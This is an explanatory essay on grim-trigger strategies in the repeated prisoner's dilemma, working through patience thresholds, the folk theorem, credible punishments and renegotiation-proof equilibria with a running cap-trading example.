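# Grim-trigger threats and displays of readiness to retaliate: when they sustain cooperation

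## The problem: cooperation without an enforcer

A party using a grim trigger strategy in a repeated relationship cooperates until the other side defects once, and then never cooperates again. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and game theorists use the grim trigger to explain how two parties can keep a bargain when no court, police force or employer will make them keep it. According to *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023), researchers have applied the underlying model to subjects including competition between a few large firms, environmental policy, international relations and personal relationships.

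In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume illustrated this problem with two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has nothing more to gain by working in his neighbour's field. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Hume's farmers face a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other.

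### A single exchange

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which a prosecutor offers each of two arrested accomplices freedom in return for testifying against the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had already studied the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

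A trade can have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 3, and both caps together at 4. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

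| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by defecting on a cooperator (4). R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate (3), and P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T above R, R above P and P above S is a prisoner's dilemma. Many researchers also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here taking turns would give each player an average of 2 per round, compared with 3 from steady cooperation.

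Bill can work out his move without knowing anything about Rose. If she hands over her cap, he gets 4 by keeping his and 3 by handing it over. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by handing it over. Keeping his cap is better by 1 in both cases. Rose's reasoning is the same, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had handed them over.

A promise to cooperate does not remove the incentive to defect. In *Legal Theory Lexicon*, Solum (2026) describes two prisoners who agree to stay silent and are then put in separate rooms, each with a confession to sign. The agreement does not change the payoffs, so each prisoner still does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Revenge that comes as a surprise does not help either, because retaliation can change a choice only if the other person expects it before choosing. In an example Solum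 takes from a 1995 American court opinion, agents arrested and separated a married couple, Cynthia and Geraldo Herrera, and Cynthia named their suppliers. Geraldo later attacked her with a hammer for talking, too late to influence her decision.

### Two numbers in place of four

It helps to put all such games on one scale. Subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then always worth 0 and mutual cooperation always 1, and two numbers describe the rest of the game:

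- g = (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting on a cooperator. In the cap trade this is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.
- l = (P − S)/(R − P), the loss from cooperating with a defector. Here it is (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

On the new scale, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, or 1.5, and the cooperator gets −l, or −0.5. Here g and l are equal because giving away a cap lowers its owner's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. In other games they can differ widely. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) includes in its survey a laboratory game in which g was 1 and l was 8, so cheating brought a moderate gain and being cheated brought a loss eight times as large.

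The rescaling assumes that people play the same way if an experimenter adds a constant to every payoff or multiplies every payoff by ten. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this on data from 15 papers and found no significant effect of either change on cooperation.

### Repetition and the discount factor

If Bill and Rose instead trade a new pair of caps by post every month, and both remember every earlier trade, whoever keeps a cap in January may get a lower payoff in February. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, written δ (delta), the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next month counts as 2.7 today, and the same payoff a month later counts as 2.43.

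This weight can represent impatience, the interest that money received today would earn, or the chance that there is a next round. If δ is the chance of a next round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two for a δ of 0.5, four for 0.75 and ten for 0.9. The mathematics is nearly the same in each case, and δ can combine interest with the chance of another round. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the formula δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r), where p is the chance that the relationship ends after a given round and r is the interest rate per round. With a 10 per cent chance of ending and 5 per cent interest, δ is about 0.86.

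In theory, an agreed last round undermines all this. Suppose Bill and Rose know that they will trade exactly ten times. In the tenth month there are no later trades to protect, so both keep their caps. Because both can foresee this, cooperating in the ninth month gains them nothing in the tenth, so they keep their caps then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier month, back to the first trade. Real people do not reason like this very consistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

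Experimenters therefore usually end the game at random, with a chance of continuing that all the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978, using a game with the same normalised payoffs as the cap trade (g and l both 0.5). First-round cooperation rose from 19 per cent of subjects when the chance of another round was 0.105 to 36 per cent when it was 0.895. The effect was weak, but each subject played only one repeated game under each condition and had little opportunity to learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled later experiments in which people played many repeated games. For the same payoffs, they estimated first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game at about 20 per cent with the low chance of continuing and 81 per cent with the high one. A higher chance of future rounds therefore does increase cooperation, though people seem to need experience before the effect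 is large.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan, with a move for every history that might arise. Four of them matter most here:

- **Always defect:** defect in every round, whatever the other side does.
- **Always cooperate:** cooperate in every round, whatever the other side does.
- **Tit for tat:** cooperate first, then copy the other side's previous move.
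- **Grim trigger:** cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever.

Suppose Rose keeps her cap in March and hands it over in all other months. Bill's moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) would be as follows.

| Bill's strategy | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
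| Tit for tat | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Rose's lapse leads to one bad month for her under tit for tat, but under grim trigger it ends the trade for good, whatever she does afterwards. Andres cites earlier experiments in which most subjects followed grim trigger, tit for tat or always defect.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Repeating the game adds others. Two players who both follow grim trigger are in equilibrium if they give enough weight to future rounds. John Nash, who gave the concept of equilibrium its modern form, made this observation in comments on a draft of Flood's report on the RAND experiment. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because two players who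 always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither can gain by cooperating with a partner who never cooperates.

Game theorists often require a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten defined in 1975. The players' strategies must still form an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone followed the strategies. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the time came.

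### Threat, commitment and display

If Bill privately settles on grim trigger but Rose thinks he is forgiving, his plan does not deter her. She keeps her cap once, expecting him to refuse to trade for a month, but he never trades with her again. Both are then stuck at 1 a month. Rose has to know about the plan for it to deter her, and Bill can try to make it known to her in different ways, which people often confuse.

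A *threat* is what one side says it will do, as when Bill writes that he will end the trading if Rose ever keeps her cap. If a shopkeeper warns a rival that he will match any price cut, and matching it would be in his interest anyway, the warning is what the economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), called "no more than a communication of one's own incentives". But if carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it, the other side has a reason to doubt it.

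A *commitment* is something one side can no longer avoid doing, or can avoid only by accepting a loss. It changes the threatener's own options, whether or not anyone hears of it. Schelling describes a driver who commits himself by speeding up until he cannot stop in time. Shouting "I won't brake" would have been a threat, which he could still have dropped.

A *display* is what one side lets the other see. Schelling's second driver yields because he realises that the first cannot stop. On a dark road with the headlights off, the first driver would be just as committed, but the second would not see this and the cars would collide. A side can also make a display without committing to anything. A firm may show a competitor that it has the cash for a long price war and remain free not to start one.

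Even knowing the other side's intentions perfectly would not settle whether they will act on them. The philosopher David Gauthier used the word "transparent" for people whose intentions others can read completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that an observer who sees such a person's intention still needs some reason to expect them to act on it if they would do better by ignoring it. What would persuade the observer varies from case to case, and only threats made as a matter of policy have to be made believable. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* contrasts the decision to declare war on Germany over Poland, which was a matter of policy, with Churchill's vow that the British would fight on the beaches, which nobody took for the product of careful calculation.

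### What the players do not know

Rose may know every number in the payoff table and still not know whether Bill is following grim trigger or always defect. This is strategic uncertainty, and it makes l matter, because a player who might meet a defector has to consider the loss from cooperating with one. In Andres's model, talking beforehand reduces this uncertainty without removing it, and the beliefs he collected in the laboratory suggest the same. Rose may also be unsure of Bill's resolve, meaning how willing he is to bear the cost of retaliating. If he stops trading, he loses his own 3 a month and she loses hers.

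A different problem arises when Bill cannot tell what Rose did. If she posts the cap and the parcel gets lost, he sees the same empty doorstep as if she had kept it. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, which means that each side sees only a noisy sign of what the other did. Rose can also make a mistake herself, such as absent-mindedly posting an empty box. She may realise this and try to make up for it, but Bill cannot tell whether she made a mistake or cheated.

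Finally, the two traders may not know how long they will keep trading, and some doubt about the end can help them both. If both knew in advance which month was the last, they would reason backward from it and defect from the first trade. But if each month is very likely to be the last, δ is low and the prospect of losing future trade does little to deter defection.

A visible readiness to retaliate can settle Rose's doubts about whether Bill would punish her. But it doesn't solve the problem of lost parcels. If Bill has bound himself to a grim trigger, one lost parcel reduces what each of them gets from 3 a month to 1. His readiness may also frighten Rose, because if he is arranging to do without her caps, he might be planning to cheat. When does a visible readiness to retaliate keep both sides cooperating, and when does it fail or do harm?

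## How the threat of permanent defection makes cooperation pay

Suppose Rose is sure that Bill will follow grim trigger. If she ever keeps her cap, she gains something that month but loses his cooperation every month after. The threat deters her if the later losses outweigh the gain.

### The patience threshold

If Rose cooperates every month, so does Bill, and she gets R each time. Call the present value of that stream V. A month from now she will face the same stream again, so V equals this month's R plus δ times V. Solving V = R + δV gives

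V = R/(1 − δ).

If she keeps her cap this month, she gets T. Bill keeps his from next month on, and she then does best to keep hers as well, because P is more than S. She gets P in every later month, which is worth δP/(1 − δ) today, so her total is

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

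δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = g/(1 + g).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by R − P gives the second form. In the cap trade, g is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

If δ is 0.5, which is above the threshold, cooperating is worth 3/0.5 = 6 to Rose. Keeping her cap brings 4 now and 0.5/0.5 = 1 from all later months together, a total of 5, so she cooperates. If δ is 0.25, cooperating is worth 3/0.75 = 4 and keeping the cap is worth 4 + 0.25/0.75 = 4.33, so she keeps it even though she knows that this ends the trade.

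Rose also cannot gain by cooperating for a while and cheating later. The course handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* works through a defection in an arbitrary later round, and the date cancels out of the inequality. As long as nobody has defected, she faces the same choice every month. If Rose also follows grim trigger, Bill faces the same choice too, so the two strategies are in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3.

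The argument goes back to the economist James Friedman's 1971 paper *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). His result applies to many games besides the prisoner's dilemma. If a game has an equilibrium when played once, and all the players prefer another outcome to that equilibrium, they can sustain the better outcome in the repeated game by threatening to switch to the one-round equilibrium for good, provided they are patient enough.

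### What moves the threshold

The same inequality can be written as a comparison of gain and loss:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

The left side is what Rose gains this month by cheating. The right side is what she loses in each later month, R − P, multiplied by the discounted number of later months. That number is 9 when δ is 0.9, 1 when δ is 0.5, and 0.5 at the threshold of 1/3, where it equals g.

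A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If having both caps were worth 5 to Rose instead of 4, she would need a δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A less valuable relationship also raises it. Suppose T is 4 again, but a market opens where each trader can get a payoff of 2 whenever their own trade has broken down. P rises from 1 to 2, and the threshold again rises to 1/2. Bill's threat is weaker because Rose loses less if the trade ends.

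δ also reflects the chance that the trade will end anyway. If Rose cares about next month as much as this one, δ is the chance that there is a next month, and cooperation pays as long as the chance of ending each month is no more than 2/3. With interest of 5 per cent a month, the limit is 65 per cent. These conditions are easy to meet. Without interest, cooperation pays even if the trade lasts only one and a half months on average.

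S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector, does not appear in the formula because Rose is certain that Bill will cooperate until she defects. This certainty is a strong assumption, and without it the threshold is a much less reliable guide to behaviour.

Even with certainty, cooperation above the threshold is possible but not guaranteed, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium there. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, one chance of continuing was well below the threshold of 1/3 and the other was well above it. The greater cooperation at the higher chance is consistent with the threshold, but the threshold does not explain why some players still cooperated in the first round at the lower chance.

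Researchers who train computer programs by trial and error on a repeated dilemma set δ themselves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that they may mistake the effect of δ for an effect of the learning method. In a game with a threshold of 1/2, finding defection at δ = 0.4 and cooperation at δ = 0.6 reflects the threshold rather than the learning method.

### Why this game has no harsher threat

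In the cap trade, Bill cannot deter a less patient Rose by threatening something worse than permanent defection. If Rose keeps her cap every month, she gets 1 when Bill keeps his and 4 when he hands it over, so she can guarantee herself at least 1 a month whatever he does. Permanent defection already limits her to 1 a month.

Game theorists call this amount the minimax payoff. For each move that Bill could make, find the most that Rose could get in reply, then take the smallest of these amounts:

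minimax payoff = min over Bill's moves of (max over Rose's moves of Rose's payoff).

If Bill cooperates, Rose's best reply earns 4. If he defects, it earns 1. The smaller number is 1, which is P.

If δ is below 1/3, therefore, no threat that Bill can make inside the game will keep Rose cooperating every month, because grim trigger already imposes the largest penalty immediately and permanently. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which, below a δ of 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. At exactly 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including the one with grim trigger.

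In some other games, players can hold each other's payoffs below the one-round equilibrium level, so harsher threats are possible. The calculation also assumes that keeping a plan ready costs nothing. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, show that any cost of keeping an unused punishment ready, however small, breaks the grim-trigger equilibrium, because each player would save by dropping the punishment.

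### The folk theorem

A threat of permanent defection can also support arrangements other than steady cooperation. Suppose Rose hands over her cap every month and Bill hands over his only in odd months. In the long run, Bill averages 3.5 a month and Rose 1.5. Rose has good reason to resent this, but 1.5 is still more than the 1 a month she would get if the trade collapsed. If each responds to any departure from the pattern by defecting forever, neither gains by departing from it once δ is about 0.77 or higher.

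The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. The theorem is called "folk" because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

In symbols, let u(t) be a player's payoff in round t. The player's average payoff is

(1 − δ) × [u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + …].

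The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the scale of a single round, so that 3 every month averages 3. Let F be the set of all weighted averages of the four payoff pairs in the table, which here are (3, 3), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1). For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the theorem is then:

For any pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂) in F that are both greater than P, there is a threshold δ* < 1 such that, whenever δ is strictly between δ* and 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players average payoffs of v₁ and v₂.

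The folk theorem can be proved by choosing a sequence of moves that produces the desired average payoffs and having the players punish anyone who departs from it. As δ approaches 1, the future loss from punishment outgrows any gain from a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's simple punishment is enough to prove the whole theorem, because the one-round equilibrium gives each player the minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the corresponding result for all two-player games, including those in which the equilibrium and minimax payoffs differ.

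The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it allows so many other equilibria that prediction is very hard. The lopsided trade is an equilibrium, and so is one in which Bill and Rose exchange caps once every ten months and average about 1.2 each. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the statement that two learning programs reached an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma "conveys almost nothing". Such a statement rules out only payoffs that are impossible or below the minimax.

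### Threats that keep everyone miserable

In the cap trade, repetition can at worst leave both traders with 1 a month, the same as they would have got from a single exchange. In other games, repetition can leave players worse off than a single round would. *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023), a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a fictional prison.

A hundred prisoners each have a dial that they can set from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred settings, and everyone wants it as low as possible. A prisoner who turns her dial from 99 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees, whatever the others do. In a single round, then, all of them would choose 30, giving everyone the lowest temperature the game allows.

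The game repeats every ten seconds, however, and the prisoners follow a rule. Everyone sets the dial to 99. If anyone sets it lower than the rule requires, everyone must choose 100 in the next round, then return to 99. A prisoner who tries 30 for one round lowers the temperature from 99 degrees to 98.31, but the next round is 100 degrees instead of 99, so she gains 0.69 degrees of relief and then loses 1. If she leaves her dial at 30 for good, the others keep theirs at 100, and the temperature settles at 99.3. A sufficiently patient prisoner therefore does best to choose 99 if everyone else follows the rule.

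Many readers asked why anyone would punish a person who had just made the room cooler. The prisoners do so because, under the rule, refusing to punish is also punished. A prisoner who refuses to choose 100 when the rule requires it lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees in that round, but her refusal sets off another round at 100, which is 1 degree hotter than it would have been. Each prisoner only has to expect the others to enforce the rule, even if none of them wants the heat. This incentive depends on the details of the rule. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a LessWrong post by another author, retells the story with a punishment of 100 degrees forever. One commenter pointed out that the prisoners would then have no incentive to carry it out, since refusing could not make things worse for them.

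A more damaging objection is that an equilibrium only has to withstand one person changing course. If two prisoners choose 30 and stick to it, the other 98 can heat the room to at most 98.6 degrees, so both rebels are better off than at the 99 degrees the rule prescribes. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to the original post, argues that the hell at 99 degrees is not robust. A milder one would be harder to leave. If the rule prescribed 80 degrees and the punishment stayed at 100, a lasting revolt would need 29 rebels to be worthwhile.

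One reader of the retelling simulated the prison with simple learning agents that switched between four strategies and favoured those that had done well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30. But the agents started with randomly chosen strategies, so few enforced the rule at first. The simulation suggests that such a group is unlikely to reach this equilibrium by chance, but it is weaker evidence about whether a group already in it would leave it.

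One character in the dialogue concludes that adding ways to punish makes worse equilibria possible but not better ones. This is true for the infinitely patient players he has in mind, who can already sustain cooperation by threatening to return to mutual defection. It's too strong for less patient players, because a harsher penalty might make cooperation possible where it wasn't before. The theorem's reasoning applies both to Bill and Rose sustaining a fair trade and to a hundred people sustaining a pointless torment. Which outcome a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another.

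### When both sides know the last round

None of these threats can deter defection in a known last round, because there is no later round in which to carry them out. If Bill follows grim trigger in a ten-month trade, Rose can cooperate for nine months and keep her cap in the tenth. Ignoring discounting, she then gets 31 in total instead of 30, and Bill has no eleventh month in which to respond.

Mutual defection in month ten was the punishment for cheating in month nine, but it cannot deter anyone if it is going to happen anyway. By backward induction, the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first trade, so the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

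The argument that a known final date makes cooperation unravel can fail in games with several one-round equilibria, as Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refundable Deposits*. Players in these games can keep a good equilibrium for the last round as a reward for earlier behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it offers no such reward. Economists have found other ways to sustain cooperation, including uncertainty about the final date and concern for reputation when players are unsure whom they are dealing with.

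Salizzoni and colleagues propose deposits, which give players something to lose even in the last period. In each period, every player may pay a sum to a neutral intermediary, who returns the money after the last period unless that player was the first to deviate. If Rose has a deposit worth 1.5 to her in month ten, she would gain 1 by keeping her cap but forfeit 1.5. She therefore cooperates, so Bill can again threaten to withhold cooperation in month ten if she cheats in month nine. Deposits can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of only two or three periods. The players need no outside authority to make them pay in, but they need an intermediary who sees what everyone did and honours the refund rule.

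Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, leaves the game alone and changes the definition of equilibrium. In a "simple Nash equilibrium", each player chooses a single probability of following a rule and uses it at every decision. Here the rule is grim trigger, and a player who departs from it does the opposite of what it prescribes. The equilibrium condition is that no player can gain by choosing a different probability. Seven proves that both players following grim trigger all the time is an equilibrium of this kind in a game of H rounds if and only if

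(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

In normalised terms, H must be at least 1 + 2g. The cap trade needs only two rounds, but it would need three if T were 5.

If Rose lowers her probability of cooperating slightly below 1, her first defection is about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds remain for punishment. She loses R − P in each of those rounds, and cooperating is better for her only if the average total loss exceeds the one-time gain of T − R from defecting.

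Suppose Bill and Rose trade for two months, and Bill always follows grim trigger. If Rose follows it with probability x in each month, her expected total is 4 + 4x − 2x². This is 6 when x is 1, 5.98 when x is 0.9, and 4 when x is 0, so she does best by always following it. She would get 7 by cooperating in the first month and defecting in the second, but under the definition, she must use the same probability in both months.

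Cooperation in Seven's model depends entirely on restricting each player to a single probability of defecting in every round. Backward induction starts from a defection in the last round alone, and in this model nobody can plan one without also becoming more likely to defect in every earlier round. The restriction may suit a person who acts from habit, or an organisation that applies one policy to every case. It doesn't give Rose a reason to cooperate in month ten if she knows which month it is and can change her mind. Seven regards the concept as consistent with the cooperation that people show in repeated dilemmas, and it fits their behaviour in the early rounds of long games with a known end. It fits the end of those games less well, because people tend to change their behaviour in the last few rounds, which a single probability rules out.

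## Would the threat be carried out?

Grim trigger can deter Rose only if she believes that Bill would stop trading with her. If she keeps her cap in March, Bill cannot recover what he lost that month, and refusing to trade from April on would hurt him as well as her. The threat is credible if he would still choose to carry it out then.

### Backing out alone

To be subgame-perfect, grim trigger has to remain an equilibrium even after a defection. Suppose Rose has kept her cap, and each trader now expects the other to defect forever. In April, Bill gets 1 if he keeps his cap and 0 if he sends it. Sending it would not change Rose's later choices, so keeping it is his best reply in April and in every later month. The same is true for Rose. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least 1/3, the threshold for cooperating in the first place.

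Rose's plan has a flaw if it reacts only to Bill's defections. If she defects in March, the plan still has her send her cap in April, because Bill has done nothing wrong yet. He will keep his, so she would get 0 when she could have had 1 by keeping hers. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, avoids this by having a defection by either player set off the punishment, so the first to defect also goes on defecting.

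Tit for tat usually fails the test. Suppose both traders follow it, except that Rose keeps her cap once, in March. In April Bill copies her and keeps his cap, while she copies his March move and sends hers. They swap roles in May and keep alternating. From April on, Bill gets 4, 0, 4, 0, ..., which is worth 4/(1 − δ²). If he overlooks the defection and sends his cap in April, both return to steady cooperation, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) to him. With a δ of 0.9, retaliating is worth about 21 and overlooking the defection is worth 30.

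Rose compares the same two streams in March, when she decides whether to defect. Any δ high enough to make her defection unprofitable therefore makes Bill's retaliation unprofitable too. Rose is willing to cooperate and Bill is willing to retaliate only when δ is exactly 1/3, where both are indifferent. Tit for tat is still an equilibrium in the weaker sense at higher values of δ, because Rose does best to cooperate if she is certain that Bill will retaliate, but she has little reason to be certain.

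### Punishments that hurt the punisher

In the cap trade, Bill at least protects himself by defecting once Rose has started to defect. In some other games, the harshest punishment hurts the player who carries it out. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which each player has a harmful move. If neither uses it, each gets 1, and if both use it, each gets −1. If only one uses it, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0.

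A player can guarantee at least 0 by never using the harmful move, so by the folk theorem, patient players can sustain any average above 0. In one perverse arrangement, both players use the harmful move together in a quarter of the rounds, chosen by a coin or die that both can see, and average 0.5 each. A player who refuses to join in gets 0 in that round instead of −1, so the arrangement needs a punishment for refusing.

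The obvious punishment is for the other player to use the harmful move alone for a while, but the punisher then loses 2 a round while the offender gets 0. The punisher would do this only under threat of a longer punishment, whoever had to impose that one would need a still longer threat, and so on. When players discount the future, distant rounds count for little, so the threats cannot keep growing. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this sequence of threats fails at every δ below 1.

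In their solution for two players, both use the harmful move for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and then return to the original arrangement. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the punishment lasts one round. Going through with it is worth a discounted average of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35 per round. A player who refuses gets 0 now and faces the same punishment next round, for an average of 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. Both therefore accept the punishment as the quickest way back to the better payoff.

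With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that punishes everyone at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin add a reward for punishing. The other players hold the offender's payoff down for long enough to cancel the gain from the offence. Everyone then moves to a new arrangement in which each punisher gets a slightly higher average payoff than they would have had without punishing. A punisher who shirks becomes the next offender and loses the bonus. This works only if the players can reward one person without equally rewarding everyone else. In a three-player example where all players always receive the same payoff, this is impossible and the folk theorem fails.

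Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, found a general way to construct credible punishments. Whenever a player deviates, the players switch to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for that player. If that player then deviates from the punishment, they restart it. Two traders need only three plans: the agreed one, a punishment for Bill and a punishment for Rose. Abreu proved that, at least when players do not randomise, these punishments can sustain any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. The same punishment can be used for every offence a player might commit, because the worst credible punishment deters any offence that a milder one would. In the cap trade, the worst credible punishment for either trader is permanent defection.

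### Forgiving "just this once"

Subgame perfection leaves out the possibility that Bill and Rose might agree to abandon the punishment. If δ is 0.9, permanent defection from April on is worth 10 to each of them, and a fresh start is worth 30. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin suggest that after one player has cheated, the other might propose to overlook it "just this once".

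If Rose foresees that offer, she expects 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 from keeping her cap in March and 30 from cooperating. She can do the same again in April. A punishment that both sides would cancel does not deter her, so the cooperation that depended on it collapses.

Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989) identifies an inconsistency in the usual argument for grim trigger. Theorists generally assume that the players settle on cooperation because both prefer it to the other equilibria. But if both believe that cooperation is sustainable, it is hard to see why one act of cheating would make them give it up. Ray (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, attributes this problem to the players' ability to keep talking. They might well carry out an agreed punishment if they could talk only once, at the start, but if they can still talk after a defection,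 they have a shared reason to cancel it.

Ray uses a two-round game to show how renegotiation can hurt the players. In the first round, they can get 4 each, though either could get 5 by cheating. The second round has one equilibrium that gives them 3 each and another that gives them 1 each. If they agree to play the better equilibrium when nobody cheats and the worse one otherwise, cheating gains 1 and loses 2 (ignoring discounting), so both comply and get 7 each in total. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the better equilibrium whatever happened in the first. Cheating then goes unpunished, and the most they can sustain is 3 each per round, or 6 in total. Renegotiation also undermines the idea of keeping a good equilibrium for a known last round as a reward for earlier behaviour.

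Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never puts the players in a position that both like less than another position it could put them in. Bernheim and Ray independently developed the same definition. Grim trigger doesn't meet it, because both traders prefer the 30 they would have had without a defection to the 10 they have after one. A punishment can meet the definition only if at least one trader doesn't want to cancel it.

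### A one-month penance

Bill would not want to cancel a punishment that benefits him. Suppose the traders agree that anyone who keeps a cap out of turn must send one the following month and get nothing back before normal trade resumes. If the offender refuses, both traders keep their caps that month, and the offender still owes a cap the next month.

If Rose defects in March, she sends her cap in April and Bill keeps his. He gets 4 and she gets 0. From May on, each gets 3 again. With δ at 0.9, the possible responses are worth these amounts, counted from April.

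| Response to Rose's defection | Bill | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect forever | 10 | 10 |
| Fresh start in April | 30 | 30 |
| One month's penance, then normal trade | 31 | 27 |

Rose would like Bill to forgive her at once, but he would lose 1 by agreeing. No other arrangement in the game would be better for both of them than the penance, so they have no shared reason to renegotiate.

Two conditions have to hold. Rose must prefer doing the penance now to getting 1 this month and facing the penance next month:

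3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + δ × 3δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3. The prospect of the penance must also deter her from defecting in the first place:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ × 3δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/3, the same patience threshold as under grim trigger. At exactly 1/3, the penance and permanent defection are each worth 1.5 to Rose in total. At higher values of δ, the penance is much milder than permanent defection but still deters her. When δ is 0.9, defecting in March would bring her 28.3 under the penance rule and 13 under grim trigger, compared with 30 for cooperating.

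*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any average payoffs above the minimax with punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell had claimed the opposite in early notes, and he and Maskin accepted the correction. Their own example of a prisoner's dilemma is the cap trade with 1 subtracted from every payoff.

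A single month of penance doesn't work in every prisoner's dilemma. In normalised terms, the offender will accept it only if δ is at least l/(1 + l), and it deters the offence only if δ is at least g/(1 + l). In the laboratory game with g at 1 and l at 8, grim trigger needs a δ of 1/2, but an offender would accept this penance only if δ were at least 8/9. Below that, the loss from being cheated is so large that the offender would rather let the relationship lapse than submit to the penance even once. Where l is smaller than g, one month may be too mild to deter the offence near the grim-trigger threshold, and the penance would have to last longer.

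### Where making up does more damage

Farrell and Maskin also worked out when patient players can sustain a given pair of payoffs in other games. For each player who might cheat, there must be a pair of moves that gives the other player at least their agreed payoff and keeps the cheater below theirs, even if the cheater makes the best possible reply. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) corrected an error in one step of their proof without changing this condition.

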